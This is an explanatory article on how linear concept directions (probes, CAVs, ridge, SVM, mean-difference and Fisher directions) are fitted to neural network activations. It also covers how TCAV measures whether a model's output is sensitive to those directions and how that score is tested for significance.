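# How linear concept directions are fitted and whether models use them

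## What is a concept direction, and what would it mean for a model to use it?

A concept direction is a vector in the space of a neural network's internal numbers that researchers take to stand for something a person can name, such as stripes, the French language or the truth of a statement. They usually find one by collecting inputs that show the concept and inputs that do not, recording the numbers the network computes for each, and training a simple classifier to separate the two groups. The classifier's weights give the direction. Researchers have used such directions to look for bias in image classifiers, to detect deceptive reasoning in language models and to change what a language model writes.

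If a classifier separates the two groups well, the network's internal numbers differ between them. We can't tell from this alone whether the difference comes from the intended concept or from something that tends to accompany it, or whether it affects the network's output.

### Activations, boundaries and directions

A neural network is a sequence of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, and passes a new list to the next layer. A layer's activation is the list it produces for a given input; many papers call it an embedding or a hidden state. A list of d numbers picks out a point in a space of d dimensions, just as three numbers pick out a point in ordinary space. In practice d is large. One middle layer of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, produces a 14 by 14 grid with 1,024 numbers at each place, or 200,704 in all. In a transformer,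 the design behind current language models, every token (a word or a piece of one) has its own activation at each layer, so measuring "the activation" of a sentence requires choosing one token position or averaging over several.

A linear classifier gives each activation h a score, w·h + b. The weight vector w has one weight for each number in h, w·h multiplies each number by its weight and adds the results, and b is a constant offset. The classifier predicts that the concept is present if the score is above zero and absent if it is below. The points that score exactly zero form the boundary, which is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and a flat surface called a hyperplane in more. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a frozen network's activations.

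Any two points on the boundary both score zero, so the difference between them has a dot product of zero with w. This means w is perpendicular to the boundary. A step parallel to the boundary therefore doesn't change the score, and a step of fixed length raises the score most when it points along w. Because moving along w is the quickest way to make an activation score more like the concept examples, w scaled to length one is treated as the concept's direction. The offset shifts the boundary without rotating it, so it doesn't affect the direction.

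Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, explained the idea with stripes and zebras. An analyst runs photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs through an image classifier, then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets by their activations at some layer. The vector perpendicular to the boundary, pointing toward the striped side, is the concept activation vector, or CAV. The network doesn't need to have had "striped" among its labels. The analyst can then take a photograph of a zebra, move its activation slightly along the CAV, and see whether the network's output for "zebra" goes up.

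We can measure how a model's output responds to a concept direction using the gradient, which lists the rates at which the output changes as each number in the activation changes by a tiny amount. The dot product of the gradient with a unit vector in the concept direction is the rate of change along that direction. Kim and colleagues define the TCAV score as the share of a class's images for which this rate is positive.

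Two other measurements describe the classifier and don't use the network's output. Held-out accuracy is the share of examples not seen in training that the classifier labels correctly. Holding examples back matters because, with sixty photographs and 200,704 dimensions, some flat boundary will separate almost any two groups, even groups formed by tossing a coin. Kim and colleagues warn that a randomly chosen set of images also yields a CAV. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random concept example scores above a random negative example, so 1 is a perfect ordering and 0.5 is guessing. AUROC depends only on the ordering, so a badly placed offset can ruin accuracy without changing AUROC.

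### From probes to CAVs to language models

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) gave the method its name and compared probes to thermometers that measure a network at many points without disturbing it. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a probe trained to predict a photograph's class from ResNet-50's input was wrong 99% of the time. For probes trained on successively later layers, the error fell almost continuously, reaching 31% at the last block of layers. A later layer cannot hold more information about the input than the layers it computes from, but it can hold that information in a form that lets a flat boundary separate the classes, and a linear probe measures only information in that form.

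Alain and Bengio also probed a small network for reading handwritten digits before it was trained, when its weights were random. The error of their linear probes still fell from 8% to 2% from earlier to later layers, so a high probe score doesn't by itself show that a network has learned anything.

Kim and colleagues kept the linear classifier but let users define the concept, with as few as thirty pictures from a search engine. Alain and Bengio had mostly predicted the network's own classes. Kim and colleagues also studied what the output responds to rather than what a layer contains. Unlike most probes, CAVs have therefore come with a test of the network's sensitivity from the start.

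Work on language largely overlapped with this. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues found that the vectors networks learn for words differ in regular ways. For example, the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" is close to the difference between those for "man" and "woman". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes how language researchers then trained probes for syntactic categories, semantic roles and sentence length, and by 2019 had built a rich catalogue of what activations contain. Researchers later applied the method to large language models and to more abstract concepts. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) gives examples that include sentiment, political perspective, truthfulness, refusal and the latitude of places.

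### The linear representation hypothesis

All of this assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which in its simplest form is the idea that neural networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. Lee and colleagues found two new papers using the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

The strong version of the hypothesis, that a network represents every concept as a direction, is almost certainly false. Several language models represent the days of the week as a circle, which takes two dimensions, so no single direction captures it. The weak version applies only to some concepts. Lee and colleagues object that it is nearly impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that a failed case was never one of those concepts. They want researchers to specify the model, the place in the network, the concept and the data for each claim. The choice of concept alone can decide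 the outcome. In a network trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes for black against white discs reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for "mine" against "yours" reached 99%. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, which seems the fair reading of this evidence.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) identifies three senses in which researchers say a model "represents" a concept linearly. In the subspace sense, pairs that differ only in the concept ("king" and "queen", "man" and "woman") differ along the same line. In the measurement sense, a linear probe can predict the concept. In the intervention sense, adding a vector to the activation changes the concept in the output and leaves other concepts alone. Park and colleagues proved that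 the three senses can be unified at the last layer of a language model, given a suitable way of measuring angles. Their proof does not cover the middle layers, where most experiments find the clearest directions.

Even in a perfectly linear network, the vector that reads a concept can differ from the vector that writes it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) illustrates this with two features, cat and happy. Using invented numbers, suppose that "cat" adds (1, 0) to the activation and "happy" adds (0.6, 0.8), so a happy cat gives (1.6, 0.8). A probe that detects cats regardless of mood must ignore the happy vector. The weights (1, −0.75) do this, giving 1 for a cat, 0 for happiness, and 1 for a happy cat. This probe is perfect, but it points about 37 degrees away from the vector that "cat" adds.

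*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) makes this point more generally. If we stretch one axis of the activation space to twice its length and adjust the next layer to compensate, the network still computes the same function. But a vector added to activations must now double along that axis, while a probe's weight along it must halve. Both are lists of d numbers, so it is easy to fit one and use it as the other.

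### Decodable, aligned, used

A concept is **decodable** at a layer if a probe can predict it from activations on examples it was not trained on. The evidence is held-out accuracy or AUROC well above chance, preferably reported with a control. A common control is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels, to measure how much of the score comes from the probe's capacity to memorise.

A direction is **aligned** if it tracks the intended concept and not merely things correlated with it. Park and colleagues give the example of a collection in which French text is disproportionately about men. A probe for French could also pick up maleness and score better as a result. Test data without this correlation, such as French text about women and English text about men, would expose the fault, but more data from the same collection would not, because the correlation is there too.

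A direction is **used** if the network's later computation depends on it to produce the output. A probe's score cannot establish this. Testing it requires altering the activation along the direction, by removing, adding or exchanging that component, and observing the output. The gradient gives a version of the same test for very small changes. Lee and colleagues also require the output to change in the way that a change in the concept would call for. If the output does not change, that does not necessarily mean the direction is unused. Barez and colleagues note that behaviour can survive the removal because the network holds the same information elsewhere.

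A probe can be accurate and aligned with its concept even if the network does not use the probe's direction. In an invented example, a network that tells zebras from horses has a layer of just two numbers, the brightness of the photograph and the amount of striping. The output for "zebra" is four times the striping, minus two. A probe for brightness with weights (1, 0) classifies every held-out photograph correctly, with an AUROC of 1. It is also aligned, since it responds only to brightness. The gradient of the zebra output is (0, 4), and its dot product with (1, 0) is zero, so doubling or erasing the brightness number would not change any photograph's label.

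Now suppose that the bright photographs in the probe's training set mostly show striped animals. The fitted direction may then lean towards striping, say to (0.8, 0.6), and its product with the gradient is 2.4. An analyst would conclude that the network relies on brightness, when the whole effect comes from the direction's striping component. A misaligned direction can therefore pass a test of use even if the network doesn't use the concept the direction is named for.

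Even a simple probe can decode a feature that the model does not use. The brightness probe does this with a single non-zero weight. For some years many researchers hoped that keeping probes simple would prevent this problem. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a survey, records the view that a linear probe reveals features the network uses, while a more complex one may find features it does not.

Real networks can also keep information in their activations that their training task doesn't need. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences so that tense couldn't help. They then trained a small nonlinear probe to tell past from present. For one type of encoder, the probe was right 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% for an encoder trained on sentences with mixed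 tenses and 50% for guessing. Much of the tense information seems to have come from the pretrained word vectors that the encoders started with. In an encoder trained on the ordinary task, starting with random vectors instead lowered the probe's accuracy from about 82% to 61%.

The gap between decoding a concept and using its direction to control output also appears in large language models. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tests, in four models, whether a linear map can recover the broader category a term belongs to and whether the directions from that map can control the model's choice of words. Two Llama models did fairly well on both tests. In Qwen3 14B, the category was often decodable, but the directions had only a weak effect on the output.

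*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) studied a probe that separates true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. It split the model's activations into many small components using a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained for that purpose. It then ranked the components by how closely they matched the probe's direction, and again by how sensitive the model's behaviour was to them. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing components that ranked high on both flipped the model's output in up to 27% of cases. Removing the same number that ranked high only on similarity to the probe flipped it in 6% of cases, compared with 1% for components picked at random.

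## How is the separating direction computed?

Two probes trained on the same activations can classify held-out examples about equally well and still have directions 30 or 40 degrees apart. This happens when the classifiers differ in what their objectives penalise, how strongly they regularise the weights, or whether they account for how activations vary within each class. Which choices are suitable depends on whether the direction is meant to detect a concept or to show how the activation changes when the concept is present.

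### From examples to a unit vector

The analyst starts with two sets of examples, usually equal in size, and their activations at one layer. In an image classifier, each activation is a grid with several numbers, called channels, at each position. Kim and colleagues flatten the grid into one vector of width × height × channels numbers. This vector preserves position, so a linear classifier fitted to it can weight stripes in the top left corner differently from stripes in the bottom right. Pooling, for example by averaging each channel over all positions, discards that information. It reduces the 200,704 numbers in the ResNet-50 layer to 1,024.

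The analyst fits the classifier, scales its weight vector to length one, and then measures accuracy on held-out data. Kim and colleagues used a test set one third the size of the training set.

For language models, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a fuller procedure in *RAPTOR*. They represent each sentence by the activation at its last token, and split the labelled sentences into about 64% for training, 16% for validation and 20% for testing. They standardise each coordinate by subtracting its mean over the training sentences and dividing by its standard deviation. They then fit a logistic regression at several penalty strengths, keep the strength with the best validation accuracy, and refit on the training and validation sentences together. They measure accuracy on the test sentences only after this refit.

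Standardising matters because the penalty on the weights applies equally to all coordinates. Without standardising, a coordinate with large values needs only a small weight to affect the score, so it incurs little penalty. After fitting, Gao and colleagues divide each weight by its coordinate's standard deviation so that the probe gives the same scores on the original activations. They then scale the vector to length one.

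### What the classifier minimises

Give each concept example the label y = +1 and each negative example the label y = −1, and write s = w·h + b for the classifier's score. The product ys is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong. Logistic regression, the linear support vector machine (SVM) and ridge regression all choose w and b to minimise the same kind of total:

average loss over the training examples + λ‖w‖²

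Here ‖w‖ is the length of w, and λ, the regularisation strength, sets how much large weights cost. The three methods differ in the loss:

- Logistic regression uses log(1 + e^(−ys)). This is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label, if we read e^s/(1 + e^s) as the probability that the concept is present.
- The linear SVM uses max(0, 1 − ys), called the hinge loss.
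- Ridge regression uses (y − s)², the squared error from treating the labels as numbers to predict.

The losses for a few values of ys show how the methods differ.

| ys | Logistic loss | Hinge loss | Ridge loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (wrong) | 1.31 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 (right, narrowly) | 0.47 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 (right) | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 (right, by a wide margin) | 0.05 | 0 | 4 |

The logistic loss never reaches zero, so every example has some influence on the fit, though an example far on the correct side has very little. Under the hinge loss, an example with ys above 1 has no influence. Ridge regression penalises a score of 3 on a concept example as heavily as a score of −1, because both are 2 away from the label of 1. Even so, its direction is often close to those of the other two, and it can be computed in closed form.

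If the two classes can be separated, the SVM finds the boundary with the widest empty band between them. The points where ys = 1 lie at distance 1/‖w‖ from the boundary on either side, so the band is 2/‖w‖ wide, and it is widest when w is as short as possible while every ys stays at 1 or more. The examples on the edge of the band, or inside it when the separation is imperfect, are the support vectors, and they alone determine the boundary. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) report in *Navigating Neural Space* that most work on CAVs uses linear SVMs. Some analysts instead use the lasso, which replaces ‖w‖² with the sum of the weights' absolute values and so sets many weights to exactly zero.

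### More dimensions than examples

If a concept example is at (1, 0), a negative example is at (−1, 0), and the offset is zero, any weight vector with a positive first entry separates them. The direction could therefore lie anywhere within 90 degrees of (1, 0).

Probes on real networks have the same problem in many more dimensions. In *FastCAV*, Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025) report that the activation after ResNet-50's last convolutional layer has 100,352 dimensions, and that of a recent vision transformer has 1,049,600. They train on 50 or 60 images per set. To fit every label exactly, a classifier has to satisfy one equation, w·h + b = y, for each image. For ResNet-50, two sets of 50 images give 100 equations in 100,353 unknowns (the 100,352 entries of w, plus b). Unless some of the activations are exact combinations of others, these equations have solutions for any labels.

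Many different directions w give the same training scores. We can add to w any vector perpendicular to all 100 activations without changing a single score, and there are at least 100,252 linearly independent vectors like this. A new image will usually have some component along them, so two probes with identical training scores can classify it differently.

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained logistic probes for 148 kinds of object, such as buildings, dogs and cars, on a late layer of ResNet-50. They trained each probe on 50 images with the object and 50 without. All 148 probes classified every training image correctly, but their average accuracy on held-out images was 81%, where guessing would give 50%. Perfect training accuracy is therefore no evidence that the network represents the concept.

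If the data are separable, logistic regression without a penalty also has no best solution. Suppose that some w and b classify every training example correctly, so that every ys is positive. Doubling w and b doubles every ys and lowers every loss, and this can be repeated without limit. The total loss approaches zero without reaching it, so the weights grow until the software stops. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues used no penalty, so they ignored the length of w and kept only its direction.

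A penalty on ‖w‖² stops the growth. It also removes any part of w that is perpendicular to all the training activations, since that part adds to the penalty without reducing the loss. The resulting w is a weighted sum of the training activations, with weights that depend on λ. In the example with two points, the penalty gives exactly (1, 0). This answer is sensible, but it comes from the penalty, since a network that represented the concept along (1, 1) could have produced the same two activations.

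The penalty can be read as a prior belief about the weights. As Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues explain, penalising the squared weights amounts to assuming that the weights come from a normal distribution, or from a Laplace distribution if their absolute values are penalised instead. The Laplace distribution has a sharper peak at zero and heavier tails. They left the penalty out because nobody knows which distribution concept directions follow.

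But if it is left out, the direction depends on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights step by step, so two analysts with the same data and objective can get different directions. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues cite a theoretical result that stochastic gradient descent, run on separable data with no offset, gradually turns towards the direction with the widest band between the classes, as an SVM would. They got noticeably different weights with Adam, another common optimiser. The reason is easy to see for runs that start from zero. Each step of gradient descent adds some multiple of the training activations to w, so w never leaves the space they span. Adam rescales the step separately for each coordinate, which can take w outside that space.

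*Concept Boundary Vectors* (Walker, 2024) also tested how tightly the classification loss constrains the direction, by rotating a fitted vector and recalculating its loss on artificial data in two and three dimensions. The loss stayed fairly low over a considerable range of angles, and the range was wider in three dimensions than in two. Walker's alternative method pairs activations on either side of the boundary between two concepts and looks for the vector most similar to the differences within the pairs. Its loss rose more sharply with rotation, so it constrains the direction more tightly, though the result is not necessarily closer to anything the network uses.

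Across six language models and six datasets, Gao and colleagues found that tuning the penalty strength λ instead of fixing it raised test accuracy at the best layer by about 3 percentage points on average. They also refitted each probe 20 times, dropping a random fifth of the training and validation examples each time, and compared the resulting directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors on the same line and 0 for perpendicular ones. In three of the models, the median similarity was 0.90 with tuning and 0.81 without. A cosine of 0.81 corresponds to an angle of about 36 degrees, which is a large change for a direction meant to represent a fixed concept.

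### The mean difference and the Fisher discriminant

We can also compute a direction without iterative fitting, by subtracting the average activation of the negative examples from that of the concept examples. This mean difference, m, does not account for how activations scatter around the two averages.

The Fisher discriminant takes the scatter into account. Let Σ be the within-class covariance, a table whose entry in row i and column j records how coordinates i and j vary together among examples with the same label. The discriminant is

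w = Σ⁻¹m

where Σ⁻¹ is the matrix inverse of Σ. Among all directions, this one gives the largest gap between the class averages relative to the spread within the classes. If both classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance, no other classifier does better.

An invented example with two coordinates, h₁ and h₂, shows how far apart the two directions can be. The concept examples average (1, 0) and the negative examples average (−1, 0), so the mean difference is (2, 0). Within each class both coordinates have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The distributions are normal. Then

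Σ = [1, 0.8; 0.8, 1], and Σ⁻¹m is proportional to (1, −0.8).

The discriminant is about 39 degrees from the mean difference. It gives h₂ nearly as much weight as h₁, although h₂ averages zero in both classes and alone can't be used to predict the label.

The large weight on h₂ corrects for noise in h₁. Because the two are correlated, h₁ tends to be high when h₂ is high, whichever class the example belongs to. The best guess at the noise in h₁ is 0.8 times h₂, and the discriminant subtracts it. For example, a negative example at (0.2, 1.5) has a positive first coordinate, so a probe along the mean difference with its boundary at zero would call it a concept example. But an h₂ of 1.5 suggests that noise has pushed h₁ up by about 1.2. The discriminant's score is 0.2 − 0.8 × 1.5 = −1, so it correctly classifies the example as negative.

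Along the mean difference, the class averages are 2 apart and the standard deviation is 1. Along the discriminant, (1, −0.8), the averages are still 2 apart, but the variance falls to 1 − 2(0.8)(0.8) + 0.64 = 0.36, so the standard deviation is 0.6. The gap grows from 2 standard deviations to 3.3. For normal distributions with equal variance, the AUROC is Φ(d/√2), where d is the gap in standard deviations and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This gives 0.92 along the mean difference and 0.99 along the discriminant.

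Logistic regression and the SVM tilt in the same way. Pahde and colleagues proved this for a similar setting, in which the concept shifts only the first coordinate and correlated noise affects both. Logistic regression maximises the expected log-likelihood, which is higher for the weight vector with less variance when two vectors put the class averages equally far apart. For separable data and large enough samples, they proved a comparable result for the SVM's margin. With a weight of 1 on the first coordinate, the weight on the second that minimises the variance is the negative of the covariance divided by the second coordinate's variance, or −0.8 in our example.

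The formula is optimal when we know the covariance Σ, but it often does poorly when we have to estimate Σ from about a hundred images. With 100,352 coordinates, Σ has about ten billion entries, and 120 examples are too few to determine them. The estimated matrix has no inverse, so software has to use a substitute. Schmalwasser and colleagues compared the held-out accuracy of a full Fisher discriminant with that of several other methods. On ResNet-50, the discriminant reached 72%, against 87% for an SVM and 89% for a direction based only on averages. On RegNetY, another large image network, it reached 63%, while the other methods all reached at least 96%. On ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, the discriminant did best, at 89%.

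### Filters and patterns

The discriminant and the mean difference serve different purposes, which brain researchers worked out before neural network researchers did. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, distinguish two kinds of vector, filters and patterns. A filter, such as a classifier's weight vector, is used to estimate a signal by multiplying each measurement by its weight and adding up the results. A pattern describes which measurement channels the signal raises or lowers, and by how much.

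Haufe and colleagues give an example with two sensors. One records the brain signal of interest plus a heartbeat, and the other records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second reading from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the filter is (1, −1). The pattern is (1, 0), because the signal is present only at the first sensor. Someone who read the filter as a map of the brain would wrongly conclude that the signal is present at both locations. Haufe and colleagues warn of the consequences this could have if a surgeon used such a map to decide where to cut.

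In another of their examples, the second channel carries no information about the class but gets twice the weight of the first, which does. The class averages are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), and the best filter is proportional to (1, 2). The first channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the label, the second has 0.04, and the filter's output has 0.92. We can't infer how a channel responds to the concept from the size or sign of its weight.

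Haufe and colleagues proved that every linear filter has exactly one corresponding pattern, provided that the part of the data left unexplained is uncorrelated with the filter's output. For a single signal, the pattern is proportional to

a = Σₓw

where Σₓ is the covariance of all the data, both classes together. Each entry of a is the covariance between one coordinate and the classifier's score. In our two-coordinate example, the spread between the class averages raises the overall variance of h₁ to 2, while the variance of h₂ stays at 1 and their covariance at 0.8. Multiplying by the filter (1, −0.8) gives (2 − 0.64, 0.8 − 0.8), or (1.36, 0). The conversion has recovered the direction of the mean difference.

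A filter and its pattern point the same way if the coordinates are uncorrelated and equally variable. Haufe and colleagues say that the coordinates of real brain recordings are hardly ever even uncorrelated. There is no obvious reason to expect this of neural network activations either, since many coordinates respond to the same features of the input. The filter and pattern differed in the happy cat example from the previous section, where the probe that detected cats regardless of mood was a filter and the vector that "cat" added was a pattern.

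Converting a filter into a pattern does not repair a bad filter. If a probe meant to detect cows has learned to detect grass, the formula accurately describes how grass appears in the activations. Haufe and colleagues caution more generally that a pattern is only as correct as the signal the filter extracts.

### PatternCAV, FastCAV and ridge regression

Pahde and colleagues applied this distinction to concept directions. An ordinary CAV comes from predicting the label from the activation, whereas their pattern-based CAV, or PatternCAV, comes from predicting the activation from the label. They fit a straight line to each coordinate's values, with the concept label as the only input, and collect the slopes into a vector. When the label has two values, each slope is the difference between that coordinate's averages for the two groups, so PatternCAV is the mean difference.

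Schmalwasser and colleagues proposed FastCAV, which averages the activations of all the examples, both concept and negative, and takes the vector from this overall average to the average of the concept examples. This needs one pass through the data and was on average 46 times faster than fitting an SVM. The speed matters to someone who wants thousands of directions from a network with a million numbers per activation.

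Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, proved that these methods give the same direction. With equal numbers of concept and negative examples, the overall average lies halfway between the class averages, so FastCAV is exactly half of PatternCAV. Unequal numbers change this factor but not the direction, and scaling to length one removes the factor. They also showed that ridge regression approaches this direction as λ grows. The ridge solution multiplies the sum of the labelled activations, Σyᵢhᵢ, by the inverse of the sum of a covariance-like matrix and λ times the identity matrix. When λ is large, the identity term dominates, so multiplying by the inverse is roughly the same as dividing by λ. The solution then points in nearly the same direction as the sum of the concept activations minus the sum of the negative ones, which is proportional to the mean difference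 if the classes are balanced.

Schnoor and colleagues need the balance condition because they write ridge regression without an offset. Fitting an offset b as well is equivalent to centring the activations first, and the limit is then the mean difference even for unbalanced classes. With an offset, the ridge direction is proportional to (Σ + λI)⁻¹m at every λ, where I is the identity matrix. At λ = 0 this is the Fisher discriminant, provided Σ has an inverse, and as λ grows it approaches the mean difference.

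| λ | Ridge direction | Angle from the mean difference | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −0.8) | 39° | 0.99 |
| 1 | (1, −0.4) | 22° | 0.98 |
| 9 | (1, −0.08) | 5° | 0.93 |
| very large | (1, 0) | 0° | 0.92 |

So an analyst who tunes λ for validation accuracy also chooses, perhaps unintentionally, where the direction falls between a filter and a pattern. Here, using λ = 1 instead of λ = 0 lowers AUROC by about one point and turns the direction by 17 degrees.

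On real image networks, FastCAV and SVM directions are similar but not identical. Schmalwasser and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.81 to 0.90, depending on the network, or angles of about 26 to 36 degrees. That is strong agreement in spaces with hundreds of thousands of dimensions, where two random vectors are almost always close to perpendicular. Held-out accuracies differed by at most three points. Schmalwasser and colleagues argue that the methods become identical if, within each class, activations are normally distributed and vary equally and independently in every direction. They call these assumptions strong, and the angles suggest that real activations don't satisfy them.

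In 1999 Shashua proved that an SVM's direction equals the Fisher discriminant computed on the support vectors alone. In two dimensions there would be only a handful of support vectors, but in the seven networks that Schmalwasser and colleagues checked, they included 52% to 88% of the concept images and 79% to almost 100% of the random ones. An SVM in these networks therefore depends on most of its training set, much as ridge regression does. If every example sits exactly on the edge of the band, the SVM's w is the shortest vector that gives every example its label as a score, and ridge regression tends to the same vector as λ goes to zero.

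The gap in accuracy is larger in language models. Across the 36 combinations of model and dataset that Gao and colleagues tested, a mean-difference probe was about 4 percentage points less accurate than their tuned logistic probe at the best layer, and about 7 points less accurate averaged over all layers. However, the mean-difference direction changed less when they dropped a fifth of the examples. Computing it requires estimating only averages, which leaves fewer sources of error but loses any accuracy that the correlations between coordinates could have added.

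### Tests of the pattern-based direction

Pahde and colleagues compared the two kinds of CAV on three image collections in which they could add or remove a concept at will. In photographs of skin lesions, they printed a timestamp on 1% of the melanoma images. In X-rays of children's hands, used to estimate bone age, they brightened 20% of the images in one class. The third collection consisted of computer-generated birds whose parts they could swap. For each image, they computed the activation with and without the concept and took the difference as the true direction. PatternCAV was closer to the true direction than the SVM's CAV was in all three collections and all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, an older image classifier. The SVM separated the examples better, as we would expect of a filter.

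This result follows largely from how the true direction is defined. If it is the change in activation when the concept appears, then it is a pattern, and a difference of averages is the natural way to estimate it. A filter would score worse even if it read the concept out perfectly. The experiment does confirm that the distinction between patterns and filters matters in trained networks, not only in examples with two coordinates.

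The bird images were also used to test sensitivity. Each of ten classes had one defining part, such as a particular wing or beak, and the other parts were random, so a network could only succeed by relying on the defining part. The TCAV score for that part should therefore be far from 0.5, which Pahde and colleagues take to mean no influence. In VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, the scores with PatternCAV were as far from 0.5 as possible, while those with the lasso, logistic regression, ridge regression and the SVM were closer to it. In ResNet-18, all five methods gave scores as far from 0.5 as possible. However, the test measures only distance from 0.5, so a score of 0, which would mean that a bird's defining part counts against its own class, is rated as highly as a score of 1.

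Pahde and colleagues also tried to repair the networks using the directions. They retrained each network with an added penalty on its sensitivity to the CAV for an unwanted cue, such as the timestamp, and measured how much the network still relied on the cue. Before the repair, a method that traces the output back to the pixels assigned 62% of the relevance in VGG16 to the timestamp. Afterwards, the share was 54 to 60% with the four filters and 26% with PatternCAV. For adhesive plasters, which occur naturally in the skin photographs, the share fell from 51% to 43 to 50% with the filters and to 31% with PatternCAV.

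The other networks gave more mixed results. ResNet-18 classified 54% of skin images correctly when every test image carried a timestamp. PatternCAV raised this to 73%, and the best filter raised it to 60%. But PatternCAV also lowered accuracy on images without timestamps from 84% to 76%, while no filter lowered it below 82%. On the brightened X-rays, logistic regression did better than PatternCAV, with 74% accuracy compared to 67%. Pahde and colleagues suggest that other useful signals may have been correlated with the brightness direction.

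Noise that is independent of the label averages out of the mean difference m, which is why PatternCAV is robust to it. A feature that is more common among the concept examples doesn't average out. If most of the striped photographs show animals, the mean difference for stripes will also include a component for animals. A filter may be able to subtract part of this component if the training set includes enough unstriped animals, but the mean difference can't.

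Pahde and colleagues accept that filters are the better choice for deciding whether a concept is present. Their example is the concept bottleneck model, which scores each input on a list of named concepts and makes its prediction from those scores. The scores must be accurate, but it doesn't matter if the vectors used to compute them also point partly along the noise.

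## How is a model's sensitivity to the direction measured?

The TCAV score is the share of a class's inputs for which a small step along the CAV raises the class's output. It takes little compute and no retraining. But a high score can come from a tiny effect, or from a direction that doesn't represent the intended concept.

### The directional derivative and the TCAV score

Suppose we cut a network at one layer. The part before the cut turns an input x into an activation a, and the part after it turns a into an output h(a) for the class we are interested in. Kim and colleagues use the logit, which is the class's raw score before the network converts scores into probabilities. Let v be the CAV, scaled to length one. The sensitivity of the class to the concept is the rate at which the output changes as we move along v, for a step ε that shrinks to zero:

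S(x) = lim [h(a + εv) − h(a)] / ε = ∇h(a)·v

The limit equals a dot product because the step moves each coordinate aᵢ by εvᵢ, which changes the output by about εvᵢ times the gradient's entry for that coordinate. Adding these changes gives ε∇h(a)·v, plus an error that shrinks faster than ε. Dividing by ε and taking the limit leaves the dot product. The gradient doesn't depend on the concept, so an analyst can compute it once for each input and reuse it for any number of CAVs.

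In an invented example, the layer has two activations, a₁ and a₂, the output is h(a) = 3a₁ − a₂², and the CAV is (0.6, 0.8). The gradient is (3, −2a₂). For an image at (1, 0.5), the gradient is (3, −1) and the sensitivity is 1.8 − 0.8 = 1. For an image at (1, 2), the gradient is (3, −4) and the sensitivity is 1.8 − 3.2 = −1.4. A small step along the CAV therefore raises the output for the first image and lowers it for the second. If the class had only these two images, its TCAV score would be 0.5.

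At some layers the score can only be 0 or 1 for any vector, including a random one. Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026) proved in *E-TCAV* that if the rest of the network is an affine map (a weighted sum plus a constant), the gradient is the same for every input, so all the sensitivities are equal. This is usually the case at the last hidden layer of ResNet and several other image classifiers.

### The significance test

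Because even a random set of images yields a CAV, Kim and colleagues train the CAV many times, typically 500, each time with the same concept images and a different batch of random images. They then run a two-sided t-test on the resulting scores, with a score of 0.5 as the null hypothesis. The test statistic is

t = (average score − 0.5) / (s/√n)

where s is the standard deviation of the scores and n is the number of runs. They also apply a Bonferroni correction for two hypotheses, which halves the p-value that counts as significant.

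The test guards against scores that are high only because of which random images were drawn. In one layer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, the concept "dotted" had a high score for zebras, but the test rejected that score. In all the layers that passed the test, "striped" was the most important concept for zebras.

Significance is a poor measure of effect size because it also depends on the number of runs. If the scores average 0.53 with a standard deviation of 0.2 and are tested against 0.5, then t is 3.4 with 500 runs, which is highly significant. With 30 runs, the number Aslam and colleagues use, t is only 0.8, which is not significant.

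The test can also pass meaningless concepts, which it was designed to catch, because all 500 CAVs share the same concept images. Suppose an analyst takes 50 random photographs as the "concept", uses the mean difference as the CAV, and works at a layer followed by an affine map. In each run, the score is 1 if these 50 photographs have a higher average class output than the 50 in the fresh batch, and 0 otherwise. If their average output is higher than that of 80% of such batches, the score will average about 0.8 over the runs. The average score is therefore the set's percentile, and for a random set it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. With 500 runs and a threshold of p = 0.025, any average below about 0.45 or above about 0.55 is significant, so about 90% of meaningless concepts would pass.

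Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, point out that the public TCAV code compares the concept's scores with those of random CAVs, while the original paper compares them with 0.5. In this example the random CAVs would also average about 0.5, so nearly as many meaningless concepts would pass as with the original test.

A permutation test avoids the problem by comparing the concept's score with the whole spread of scores from meaningless directions. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (Pfau, Young and colleagues, 2021) uses one in its method, RCAV (robust concept activation vectors). The method shuffles the labels of the concept images, trains a CAV on the shuffled labels, records its score, and repeats this up to 500 times. The p-value is the share of these scores that are at least as far from neutral as the concept's score.

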